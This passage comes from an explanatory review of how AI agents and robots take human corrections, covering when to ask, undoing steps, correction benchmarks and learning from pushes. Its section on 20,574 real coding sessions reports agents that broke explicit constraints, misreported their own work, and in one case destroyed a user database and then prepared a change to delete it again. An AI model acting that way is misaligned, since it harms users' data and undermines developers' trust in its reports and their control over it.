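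Whether this is good enough depends on how much time is lost to questions and missed interventions. Suppose a question takes one minute and each missed intervention wastes L minutes. The trained model's 16 questions and 29 misses would take 16 + 29L minutes, while asking at every step would take 251. Asking every time saves time once L exceeds about eight minutes. The tasks in CowCorpus lasted two minutes or less on average, so most misses would waste less than eight minutes. The predictor would ask far too rarely for a coding agent that might run for an hour in the wrong direction.

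In a user study, the researchers added predictors of this kind to the agent, which then asked only when it expected the user to intervene. The 16 participants rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original group had rated the earlier version. Average agreement that the agent saved them time rose from 4.05 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is weak evidence, because only four of the 16 had used both versions and the study measured opinions, not completed tasks.

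### Confident mistakes

An agent that is confidently wrong doesn't ask for a correction. If the coding agent estimates only a 1% chance that the migration is a mistake, its expected loss on a 30-minute task is 18 seconds, and a one-minute question seems wasteful. But if the true chance is 30%, the expected loss is nine minutes. Both of LazyDAgger's failures in the cloth-folding trials happened this way. The robot's action was far from what the person would have done, but the robot predicted that it was close and carried on.

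The methods above reduce this problem but can't remove it, because each relies on an estimate learned from past data. The rule still offers some protection when a mistake would take a long time to repair. If the repair would take 40 hours, even a 1% chance of the mistake justifies a question that takes 11 minutes. Developers can therefore list actions that always require a question, such as deleting a database, and rely less on the agent's confidence. But the list covers only dangers they have thought of, and frequent requests can lead people to approve without looking.

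### Comparison with people who watch

A person watching the agent can notice a mistake the agent is confident about, but only if she is paying attention. Several experiments directly compared machine-gated methods with HG-DAgger, in which the teacher decides when to take over.

| Task | Teacher | HG-DAgger | Machine-gated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring on a peg, simulated | One person | 57% | 73% (ThriftyDAgger) |
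| Cable routing, real robot | One person | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 (ThriftyDAgger) |
| Three simulated robots at once | Ten people | 5.1 tasks | 9.2 tasks (ThriftyDAgger) |
| Driving, simulated | Trained network | 61% | 82% (AIM) |
| Moving through four rooms, simulated | Trained network | 20% | 63% (AIM) |

The experiment with three robots is the best evidence for letting the agent ask for corrections. With HG-DAgger, the ten participants had to watch all three robots continuously. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a card-matching game and stopped when a robot asked for help. The robots completed almost twice as many tasks with ThriftyDAgger, and the participants reported less mental effort and frustration.

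The advantage with a single robot is less certain. In the simulated ring task, the person performed about 44 actions per successful training run with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger, so the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger may have done better partly because it had more examples. The difference in the cable task was only two trials.

AIM's results depend on how the researchers counted the teacher's time. Each method had 2,000 steps of the teacher's involvement. For HG-DAgger, the researchers counted every step the teacher watched, so the teacher gave only about 900 corrective actions in the driving task. For AIM, they counted only the steps on which the teacher acted, and the robot practised alone for another 5,800. The comparison shows that asking saves watching time, but not that AIM chooses better moments for correction. Cai and colleagues also tested PVP, another method in which the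 teacher decides when to step in. After about 5,000 total steps, PVP's car matched the teacher in dangerous situations about as well as AIM's, and its corrections were about equally informative. The counts also leave out the time a person would need to return to the robot after each request.

### Correction before the mistake

Developers can help a person watching the robot see mistakes coming, instead of waiting for the robot to ask for a correction. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the person wears a headset that draws the robot's next 1.5 seconds of planned movement in the space around it. The person still decides when to take over, but can do so before the robot carries out a bad plan.

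While she controls the robot, its policy keeps proposing movements every half second without carrying them out. When a proposal looks acceptable, she lets go. The method treats the earlier proposals as rejected and pairs each one, A⁻, with the movement that the robot actually made from the same moment, A⁺. Let ℓ be the policy's usual imitation loss, which is lower for movements that the policy is more inclined to produce. Training then reduces

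−log σ(β[ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)])

along with the imitation loss on the original demonstrations. As in the driving method that adds lessons for predicted states, the robot learns from the contrast between its plan and the correction. But here both movements start from the same real state, so the method doesn't have to assume that a correction would still be suitable a few steps later.

The researchers collected five episodes of corrections for each condition on tasks such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. For a policy trained from scratch, their method averaged 70.3% success on four tasks, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. For a pretrained model, it averaged 76.9% on three tasks, compared with 57.8% for HG-DAgger.

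In these comparisons, both the timing of the corrections and the training method changed. Jiang and colleagues tested each change separately with the smallest sets of demonstrations. The table shows average success over the four tasks, with 25 trials per task.

| Corrections collected | Imitation | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Without a preview | 37% | 31% |
| With a preview | 40% | 54% |
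| A mixture of both | 52% | 12% |

Earlier corrections barely helped when the robot simply imitated them, and preference training did not help without earlier corrections. Combining the two worked well, but imitating a mix of early and late corrections worked almost as well. Early corrections also led to about a tenth as many unnecessary recoveries, in which the robot backs away and tries again even though nothing has gone wrong.

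Even with a preview, people will notice some mistakes only after they happen, so corrections from everyday work will probably include some made before the mistake and some made after. Preference training did worst on this kind of mixed data (the 12% result).

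## Correcting a run that is already under way

Correcting a running agent differs from editing a finished email because the agent has often already built other work on the mistake. It then has to drop its plan, work out which completed steps depended on the mistake, undo them where it can, and continue from what is left.

### The migration, stopped at step 14

In the database example, the developer stops the agent at step 14 and tells it that a one-line change would have been enough. Suppose the agent had spent its first eight steps reading the code and writing a test. The repair would then look like this:

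| Step | What the agent did | What to do after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Read the code and found the column | Keep what it learned |
| 8 | Wrote a test that saves an empty value | Keep, since the one-line change must pass it too |
| 9 | Chose a full migration | Choose the one-line change instead |
| 10–11 | Wrote the migration scripts | Delete them |
| 12 | Adapted other code to the new structure | Restore the earlier version |
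| 13 | Ran the migration on the shared test database | Reverse it, and check whether it broke colleagues' work |

Starting over would waste the first eight steps and still leave the shared database changed. Continuing without repair would leave behind scripts and adapted code that no longer have a purpose. The agent also has to fix the database before it tests the one-line change, or it will be testing against the wrong structure.

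An agent can accept a correction without applying it to the work already under way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how the correction appears in the conversation while the plan, the choice of files and the half-written code still reflect the old assumption.

### How far to go back

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose a rule for choosing which steps to undo. They first sort an agent's actions into four classes:

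- Some actions change nothing, such as reading a file, and need no repair.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. The agent can delete a file it has created.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make up for them, such as cancelling a booking for a fee.
- Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of some data, have permanent effects.

If the agent has already taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the corrected request, no method can fully satisfy that request. Mistakes that are hard to recover from limit even a perfect teacher in the same way.

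When a correction arrives, their algorithm does the following:

1. Find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the corrected request. A language model judges each candidate.
2. Undo or compensate for that action and everything after it.
3. Remove those steps from the agent's history, and plan again from there.

Going back further would discard more work and require more compensating actions, while going back less far would leave the conflicting action in place. The rule therefore removes the conflict with the least discarded work and the fewest compensating actions, provided that reversible actions never need to count as conflicts.

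That assumption fails in the database example. Running the migration at step 13 is the first conflicting action that cannot be exactly undone, so the rule would return the agent to step 12, with the scripts still in its files and the migration plan still in its history. The developer would want it back at step 8. A checkpoint saved at step 8 could restore the files and the history, but not the shared database.

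Zhai and colleagues tested the rule with DeepSeek-V3, which used simulated tools to plan events, arrange travel and publish reports. Partway through each run, a message contradicted something the agent had already done. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the correction | Quality | Earlier actions discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew the correction from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,000 |
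| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.4 | 117,000 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 | 137,000 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the correction | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Going back to the earliest conflict worked about as well as restarting and kept nearly all the earlier work, but it used more tokens, so it is most useful when actions are slow, expensive or visible to other people. Undoing work helped most when the message narrowed the request (2.72, compared with 1.92 for continuing without undoing anything) and made no difference when the message only added something. Going back discarded less than one earlier action on average, so these tests provide little evidence about mistakes that several later steps depended on.

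### Interrupted web agents

*When Users Change Their Mind* measured how well agents working on websites handle corrections. It used 165 tasks on test versions of a forum, a shop, a map and two other sites. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an incomplete or inaccurate opening request and a later message correcting it. The later message supplied a missing detail (an addition), corrected a wrong one (a revision), or removed a condition the user did not need (a retraction).

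The agent first carried out the opening request to the end. The researchers then replayed the first 60% of its actions, delivered the message and let the agent continue. In the comparison run, the agent never received the message, but the researchers still judged its result against the final request. Each cell below gives the success rate without the message, then with it.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
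|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

All six models used the messages, but only Opus succeeded more than half the time. The comparison doesn't show how much learning something late hurts performance, because no agent received the full request at the start. Some of the failures may have occurred simply because the tasks were hard.

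The next table shows how the message changed the average number of actions and output tokens per task.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.0 actions, +138 tokens | −4.4, −785 | −8.1, −1,061 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.8, +671 | −2.6, −202 | −5.4, −137 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0, +1,699 | −2.2, −204 | −6.7, +9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.2, +186 | −1.0, −49 | −6.5, −330 |
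| Qwen3 | +0.4, +38 | +0.8, −99 | −5.8, −156 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.5, +89 | +1.2, +1,146 | −1.7, −287 |

Retractions shortened the work for every model, probably because an agent without the message kept trying to meet a condition that no longer mattered. Additions hardly changed the number of actions, but they made the models write more, and Haiku's output grew by 44%. Most successful agents finished within about ten actions of the message. Messages seldom made an agent fail a task it would have completed without them. This happened in at most 10 of the 165 tasks for any model and kind of message.

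In a typical failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. Another agent succeeded by changing the field and having the site recalculate both routes before it answered.

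The effect of timing is unclear. Opus succeeded more often when the message came 80% of the way through a run (57%) than at 20% (47%). The researchers conclude that weaker models do worse with late messages, but they report the same figures for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four positions, which suggests a copying error. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* found that late information can also disrupt a model's ongoing reasoning before it has taken any action.

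### Whether newer models do better

The models in that study are about a year old. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on coding tasks. They saved each agent's state partway through a task and continued from it twice, once unchanged and once with a change that affected the task.

| System | Success without the change | Success with the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% |
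| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had almost always succeeded at revising a single text when given exact feedback. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a model that revises a text well may still fail to adapt a long task.

The drop also overstates how hard it is to follow a correction. After a change, the agent had to pass additional checks, such as whether it had preserved work that was still valid, so the task itself became harder. Only three of the twelve kinds of change concerned what the user wanted: newly disclosed requirements, corrective feedback and revised goals. The others included altered tools and edits by colleagues. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed the original bug and passed all 39 original tests, but removed a function that a colleague had just added.

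The strongest models had more trouble with late changes than with early ones. Huang and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded both with and without the change, or had finished before the change came. For GPT-6 Astra, this rate was 20 percentage points lower when the change came late rather than early.

In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a correction more cleanly by giving agents the same final information either at the start or as a correction during the task. They tested 15 open-weight models on 24 tasks. Of the 360 model-task pairs, 52 succeeded with the information at the start but failed with the correction, and 20 did the reverse, so the success rate was about nine percentage points lower with the correction. Each model tried each version of a task once, so some of these differences were chance. The correction came when the agent first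 used the outdated information, before it could build much on it, so later corrections might do more harm.

Agents handle new information more easily when it doesn't make earlier work wrong. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 frontier models add features to existing software. On average, the models completed 40.3% of tasks when they received every requirement at the start and 51.6% when the requirements came in stages. Reports of failures raised the average to 64.1%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 72.1%. But requirements in these tasks only accumulated, so agents never had to remove correct work. Similarly, *DeskCraft* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, working in desktop software, handled specific revision requests better than interruptions that required a new plan.

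Even in the staged tasks, repairs were often incomplete. When a stage failed its checks, the models fully fixed it within two corrective attempts only 15.4% of the time. After 20.9% of successful repairs to a single requirement, another stated requirement was still unmet. The models later broke 11.4% of the requirements they had already satisfied. An agent therefore has to recheck the whole task after a correction, not just the fault the user mentioned.

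### Corrections in 20,574 real sessions

Those experiments used scripted messages. Tang and colleagues studied what happened after real developers objected, using 16,118 episodes from 20,574 coding sessions. In 38.33% of episodes, the agent had broken an explicit constraint, such as an instruction to reuse an existing to-do list. It had misread the developer's intention in 27% and misreported its own work in 23%, with some episodes falling into more than one group. Broken constraints were more common with agents that run in a terminal (49%) than with those in a code editor (32%).

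One developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. An agent made a change to the cloud settings that recreated the user database and destroyed existing data. After the developer objected, the agent prepared another change that would have deleted the database again. The developer then told it to stop making changes and only plan a safe recovery.

The logs showed a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after an explicit correction, and in 3% it corrected itself. Developers often report a failure but move on without comment once the code works, so problems with no logged resolution may still have been fixed.

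The second figure is also hard to interpret because the study counted an episode only if the developer objected, which excludes mistakes the agent fixed before anyone complained. Chat logs also miss cases where developers quietly fix the code themselves or give up on the agent, and they often don't show why the agent went wrong. The researchers could not determine the cause in 27% of episodes.

Problems tended to continue into the next session on the same project. The chance of an episode was 51.9% after a session with at least one, compared with 33.6% after a session with none. Agents may be losing earlier corrections when a new session starts. But a difficult project or a demanding developer would produce the same pattern, and the study can't separate these explanations.

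### Plans that users can edit

One way to keep a correction local is to show the user a plan and let her change only the part that is wrong. In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) built such a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan lists completed and pending steps. The user can edit a pending step, type an instruction or draw on a screenshot to show where the agent should click. The system then proposes a new plan for her approval, changing only the pending steps.

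Completed steps stay in the record even if they were mistakes, so the new plan has to include any steps needed to undo them. In the database example, it would begin by reversing the migration.

Venkatesan and colleagues ran the agent on 38 difficult tasks, and it failed to complete 26 of them. When a person corrected it during a second attempt, it completed 17 of the 26 fully and 6 partly, with about two corrections per task. This is an upper limit on what ordinary users might achieve, because the person was the paper's first author. The researchers also didn't compare these runs with second attempts that used ordinary text instructions, so it is uncertain how much the editable plan itself helped.

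### Task definitions that last

A task definition records what the user wants, unlike a plan, which describes what the agent will do. If the agent keeps the definition separate from the conversation, a correction can change one requirement without changing the others.

*CohortFlow* (Chen, Serapio and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects patients for medical research and redoes only the work affected by a correction. Suppose a researcher asks for patients with type 2 diabetes or hypertension, then adds that they must be under 40. The system adds the age limit to its definition, keeps the two lists of patients it has already found, checks ages and combines the results. It uses a record of which calculations depend on which requirements to determine what to redo. Going back to an earlier point in the run would instead discard everything after that point, including work unrelated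 to the change.

The researchers compared these local updates with writing the whole definition again, using a small model, Qwen3-8B, and 126 corrections.

| Measure | Local update | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of individual requirements (F1 score) | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| Average time for a correction during a run | 38.8 seconds | 69.7 seconds |
| Total tokens per correction | 4,655 | 3,996 |
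| Correct "and/or" logic, 35 cases | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Asked about an ambiguous correction, 8 cases | 1 | 4 |

Local updates were 44% faster and about as accurate on individual requirements, though they used more tokens. They may be worse at keeping the requirements consistent with each other, but the last two comparisons are too small to be sure. The reuse of earlier results was tested with only three corrections.

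*Serving a Revisable World* (2026) applies a similar idea to the computers that run the model. Its system stops the outdated run and lets the new one reuse whatever is still valid. This reduced the median wait for the new run's first output by 17.1%.

Coding agents need a lasting record of corrections because a correction can matter long after the step that prompted it. In round 10 of an example from *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), the user replaces one field in a program's output with two new ones. The request in round 15 concerns something else, but the program must still leave out the old field. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping a single specification that explicitly replaces earlier proposals and gives reasons for decisions that someone might otherwise reverse by accident. In the database example, the specification could state that the column needs only a one-line change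 because colleagues share the test database.

A written record can go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects where the code no longer matched AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote existing code but usually followed the outdated file when it wrote something new. With one added sentence, both agents matched the existing code in 91.4% of their choices, and neither rewrote any of it.

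But existing code is not always the better guide. After the developer stops the migration, the project still contains the scripts and adapted code from steps 10 to 12. An agent that follows the code would treat these leftovers as the intended design, so someone has to remove them as well as update the instructions.

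## Inferring what a person wants from a partial correction

A correction usually covers only a few steps, so an agent can repair its current run and still make the same mistake elsewhere. To apply the correction more widely, the agent has to infer what the person wants from the task as a whole.

Suppose a person pushes a robot arm aside so that it doesn't carry a cup of coffee over her laptop. Robots that work near people often use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring. It yields to the push and returns to its planned path when she lets go, so she has to keep pushing until the cup has passed the laptop. A robot that copied the push would move that part of its path but could still carry the coffee over a second laptop further on. If it instead treats the push as evidence that she wants coffee kept away from laptops, it can also change parts of the path she never touched.

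### Features, weights and effort

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues turned this idea into a model, and Losey and colleagues later gave a fuller account. As in coactive learning, the person values a trajectory ξ by a weighted sum of its features, θ·Φ(ξ). The robot can measure the features Φ, such as the cup's height, but doesn't know the weights θ. Pushing the robot takes effort, so she would prefer it to get the task right without her.

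The model assumes that people tend to make pushes that improve the outcome, though not always the best ones. To apply this exactly, the robot would have to work out how well the rest of the task would go after every possible push, for every possible set of weights. That takes too long while the arm is moving. The researchers therefore convert each push into an intended trajectory ξ_h, the whole path the person would presumably like, and compare it with the robot's planned path ξ_r:

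P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

A correction is more likely when the new path is more valuable, and less likely when it departs further from the old one. The distance term represents effort, and λ sets how much effort matters.

### From a brief push to a whole path

The robot fills in the rest of the path by smooth deformation, as in Jeon and colleagues' account of a correction:

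ξ_h = ξ_r + κA⁻¹U

U contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros at all other times, κ sets the size of the change, and the matrix A determines how the change spreads along the trajectory. Losey and colleagues chose a matrix that links each point to its neighbours; without those links, only the pushed point would move.

With that matrix, the displacement shrinks steadily with distance from the push. Suppose a path has points numbered 0 to 10, and a push moves point 5 sideways by 10 centimetres. Points 4 and 6 then move 8 centimetres, points 3 and 7 move 6, and the ends do not move. Bajcsy and colleagues used a matrix based on acceleration instead, which bends the path in a smoother curve. The same push can therefore imply different paths depending on the matrix, which the developers choose rather than the person pushing.

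### Deriving the update

The formula gives the probability of a correction for known weights, but the robot knows the correction and needs the weights. The derivation has four steps:

1. To turn the formula into a true probability, the robot must divide by a total over every path the person might have intended. The researchers approximate that total using paths close to ξ_r, which gives P ≈ exp(θ·[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²).
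2. Before any correction, they assume that the weights lie near a starting estimate θ₀, following a bell curve with variance α.
3. They treat each push as separate evidence, multiply the probabilities and take logarithms. The most probable weights then maximize Σ θ·[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2α), where the sum covers all pushes so far. The effort term has dropped out because it does not contain θ.
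4. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + α Σ [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)].

Each new push therefore changes the weights by

θ ← θ + α[Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

This is the coactive learning rule with step size α, except that the improved path is guessed from a push. The starting assumption in step 2 is essential because, without it, larger weights would always make the push look more probable and the estimate would grow without limit.

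Because the update doesn't account for effort, a gentle push changes the weights less than a firm one, even if both people want the same thing and one is just tired. The robot keeps only a single best estimate of the weights, so it doesn't track its uncertainty and never moves to learn more about them.

These shortcuts seem to reduce performance only slightly in simple cases. In a simulated task with only two possible objectives, Losey and colleagues compared their quick method with a fuller calculation that tracked the probability of each. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, the normalized loss relative to ideal behaviour was 0.62 for the quick method and 0.55 for the fuller one.

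Treating each push as separate evidence can also lose information. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that people often need several connected corrections to fix an intricate task. Someone might push a robot arm away from a laptop, which also lifts the cup it is holding, and then push the arm back down. Interpreted separately, the two pushes suggest that the person first wanted the cup higher and then lower.

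### The coffee cup and the laptop

Suppose the robot measures two features on a scale from 0 to 1, the cup's average height above the table and its average distance from the laptop. Both features start with a weight of zero, and the robot has a fixed penalty for long paths, so it plans a straight line over the laptop.

The person pushes the arm sideways and slightly down. After deformation, the average distance from the laptop rises from 0.20 to 0.50, and the average height falls from 0.60 to 0.55. With α = 2, the new weights are:

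- distance from the laptop: 0 + 2 × 0.30 = 0.60
- height: 0 + 2 × (−0.05) = −0.10

The robot now plans again. The table shows how four possible paths score before and after the push.

| Path | Height | Distance from laptop | Length penalty | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Lower, over the laptop | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
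| Around the laptop | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| Lower, around the laptop | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.14 |

When the person lets go, the arm goes around the laptop instead of returning to the straight line. It keeps farther away than her push implied, because the weight applies to the whole path. The robot would also tend to avoid a second laptop near the end of the path. The lower route around the laptop is now almost as attractive, although she may have pushed the arm down by accident.

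In their experiments, Losey and colleagues had the robot replan the whole path from its starting point rather than from wherever the person had pushed the arm. If the robot always replanned from the arm's current position, the arm would never resist, and the person couldn't feel whether the robot still planned to go somewhere else.

### What learning from a push saved

In a simulated laptop task, a robot that learned from each push followed the preferred path by itself after four corrections. When the robot only deformed its path, each push fixed a small stretch, and the simulated person had to make more corrections and put in more effort.

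The main experiment with people compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that used impedance control. Bajcsy and colleagues recruited ten people aged 18 to 34 from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, to work with a real seven-jointed arm. In the three tasks, the arm tilted a cup, carried it too high or carried it over a laptop. Participants saw the desired path beforehand and tried to get the arm to follow it with as little pushing as possible. Each person attempted every task twice with each robot, and the order of the robots varied. Losey and colleagues report the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

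People used less total force and spent less time pushing with the learning robot, and the arm came closer to the desired behaviour. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but the tests seem to have treated the 120 runs as independent although only ten people produced them, so the p-value probably overstates the certainty. The survey comparisons do account for the number of people. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale, where higher is better.

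| Rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little effort | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The learning robot was no easier to predict than one that forgets every push, which at least behaves consistently. One participant said that after a hard enough push, the learning robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly.

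The experiment is good evidence that learning from pushes is better than ignoring what they mean. It is weaker evidence of how well the model can infer a person's own preferences, because the researchers chose the objective and gave the robot the relevant feature, leaving only one weight unknown in each task.

### Comparing a correction with nearby paths

Developers can't foresee everything a person might care about, so choosing the features in advance is a serious limitation. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey replace the weighted sum with a neural network that scores each state directly. The total score of a trajectory is R(ξ).

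Their method treats each correction as a set of preferences. The corrected segment should score higher than the segment it replaced, and higher than small random variations of itself. Training uses the same logistic formula as preference training on edited drafts. One network can learn from corrections, demonstrations and rankings, because a demonstration should score higher than slightly altered versions of itself, and rankings already compare trajectories. The method compares only the segment that the person corrected, so it needs no assumption about how her push would extend to the rest of the path.

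Coactive learning assumes only that the corrected path is better than the original, whereas Mehta and Losey's method also assumes that it is better than similar paths. This second assumption is doubtful for many real takeovers, given that 30% of those in the Q-OIL study left the robot further from its goal. Mehta and Losey acknowledge that their method can learn a persistent bias, for example from someone who can't reach the far side of the table.

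Whether the neural network or the weighted-sum method works better depends on which features the robot is given beforehand. In one test, simulated people taught a real robot arm three tasks with one demonstration and 19 corrections. When the robot had all the relevant features, the network did no better than the weighted-sum method on two tasks and worse on the third. When the robot had only the distance to the goal, the network did better on two tasks, with no clear difference on the third. When the robot had no features, the network did better on all three.

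In another simulation, in which each method received six inputs, learning from corrections alone worked better than learning from demonstrations alone or rankings alone, and combining all three worked best. Mehta and Losey attribute the advantage of corrections to timing, because each correction responded to the robot's latest attempt, while the demonstrations all came before the robot had learned anything.

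Fifteen people also taught a real robot arm without predefined features, each giving two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. The combined method came closer to the intended behaviour than two rival methods on every task, and beat a third on one task. The rivals used different mixtures of feedback, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the new way of interpreting corrections.

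### Testing the weighted sum on real corrections

In a weighted sum, more of a feature is always better or always worse. It can't represent the preference of someone who wants a cup carried about ten centimetres above the table, neither higher nor lower, unless the developers define a feature for that preference.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested the assumption on 876 corrections from the 120 people in the block-placing experiment described earlier. They trained both weighted sums and neural networks to score the corrected movement above the one it replaced, then used the scores to infer where the person wanted the block. The features described how the arm moved relative to each possible goal, including its progress. The table shows the error in the inferred goal, where zero is a perfect match.

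| Comparison used in training | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole movement | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Point by point | 1.57 | 0.07 |

The neural network was better either way, but its advantage was by far the largest when it compared the two movements at 30 matching points. An average over the whole movement can hide where the person made a change. Wang and Fitzgerald also trained networks on the robot's motion before the push, assuming that the motion's value fell steadily until the person stepped in. These networks inferred the goal nearly as well.

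These results don't rule out weighted sums for simpler preferences, such as keeping a cup low. Finding a target position is a different problem, and a weighted sum might have worked better with different features. The researchers also didn't use the learned scores to control a robot, so their effect on later behaviour is unknown.

### Adding words to a push

Words can identify the feature a push was meant to change. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine the two in a single update. When a person pushes and speaks, a language model reads her words alongside the changes in features that the push caused. It picks out the relevant features, suggests a change kᵢ to each weight and estimates how reliable the suggestion is. For feature i,

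θᵢ ← θᵢ + (vᵢΔΦᵢ + kᵢ) / (vᵢ/αᵢ + 1)

where ΔΦᵢ is the change caused by the push, vᵢ is the uncertainty of the language model's suggestion, and αᵢ is large for relevant features and small for others. If the words are vague, vᵢ is large and the update is close to αᵢΔΦᵢ, the rule for a push alone. If they are clear, vᵢ is small and the update is close to kᵢ.

Suppose the person in the coffee example also says, "Keep it away from the laptop!" For distance from the laptop, let α = 2, v = 1 and k = 0.8. The weight rises by (0.30 + 0.8) / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the push alone. She didn't mention height, so its α might be only 0.02. With no reliable suggestion from the language model, the weight on height then falls by 0.001 instead of 0.10.

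In a simulated drive past a traffic cone and a puddle, this reduced the error in the learned weights from 0.59 with steering corrections alone to 0.08. But a version that left the steering correction out of the update did about as well in most simulations, because the simulated instructions closely matched the robot's features.

In a test with real people, fifteen non-experts taught a simulated car with a steering wheel and spoken instructions. Some said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't name a feature. The full method learned more accurate weights than steering or language alone. Participants ranked it above both, but they didn't find it significantly easier to use than steering alone.

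Speech also takes time to process. Recording, transcribing and interpreting an instruction took roughly three to six seconds in Abi Nader and colleagues' studies. The robot arm in the coffee experiments completed its path in 15 seconds, so it might pass the laptop before a spoken correction took effect.

A system can respond faster by changing the trajectory directly. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a robot that began to carry out spoken changes an average of 1.7 seconds after the person stopped talking. In a feeding task, users made it move three to four times faster than its cautious starting speed. That may be enough for one meal, but the robot would have to learn a preference from the command if it is to start the next meal at the right speed.

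### Typed corrections to language-model agents

A language-model agent faces a similar inference problem. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) models the user's intent as a hidden state that the agent must infer from her messages and the history. In the robot model the weights stay fixed during a task, but here the intent can change at every turn. A correction may reveal what the user wanted all along, or she may have changed her mind. An agent that mistakes a change of mind for what she wanted all along could learn to avoid work that was right at the time.

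The agent also lacks a short list of features whose weights it can adjust. And as with an edit to an email, it can't be sure of the developer's reason from her message about the one-line change. She may prefer small changes in general, want agents to leave the shared database alone, or care only about this column.

*TellOnce* handles this by turning each correction into a written rule with a stated scope, which later feedback can revise. After the correction about the migration, an agent might record "do not run migrations on the shared test database". If the developer later asks for a migration on that database, the agent can narrow the rule to migrations she hasn't requested.

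## How partial corrections mislead, and the safeguards

A partial correction can teach a learner something the person never meant. In the coffee example, the push moved the cup away from the laptop but also lowered it slightly, and the robot learned from both changes.

### Side effects of a push

Suppose the person pushes less carefully, raising the cup's average distance from the laptop by 0.2 but lowering its average height by 0.1. With α = 3, the weight on distance again becomes 0.60, but the weight on height becomes −0.30, as if she also wanted the cup carried low. The table shows scores for the four paths from the earlier example, first with both weights changed and then with only the weight on distance changed.

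| Path | Both weights changed | Only distance changed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Lower, over the laptop | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Around the laptop | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Lower, around the laptop | 0.08 | 0.17 |

With both weights changed, the robot takes the lower route around the laptop, and she has to push the cup back up.

Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018, which Losey and colleagues describe in full. The robot changes only one weight at a time, so it has to work out which one the person had in mind. If she wanted to change only weight i, an ideal push would alter the features in the same direction as a small change in that weight would alter the robot's own plan. Calling that direction Jᵢ, and the observed change in features ΔΦ, the method assumes

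P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ·ΔΦ|)

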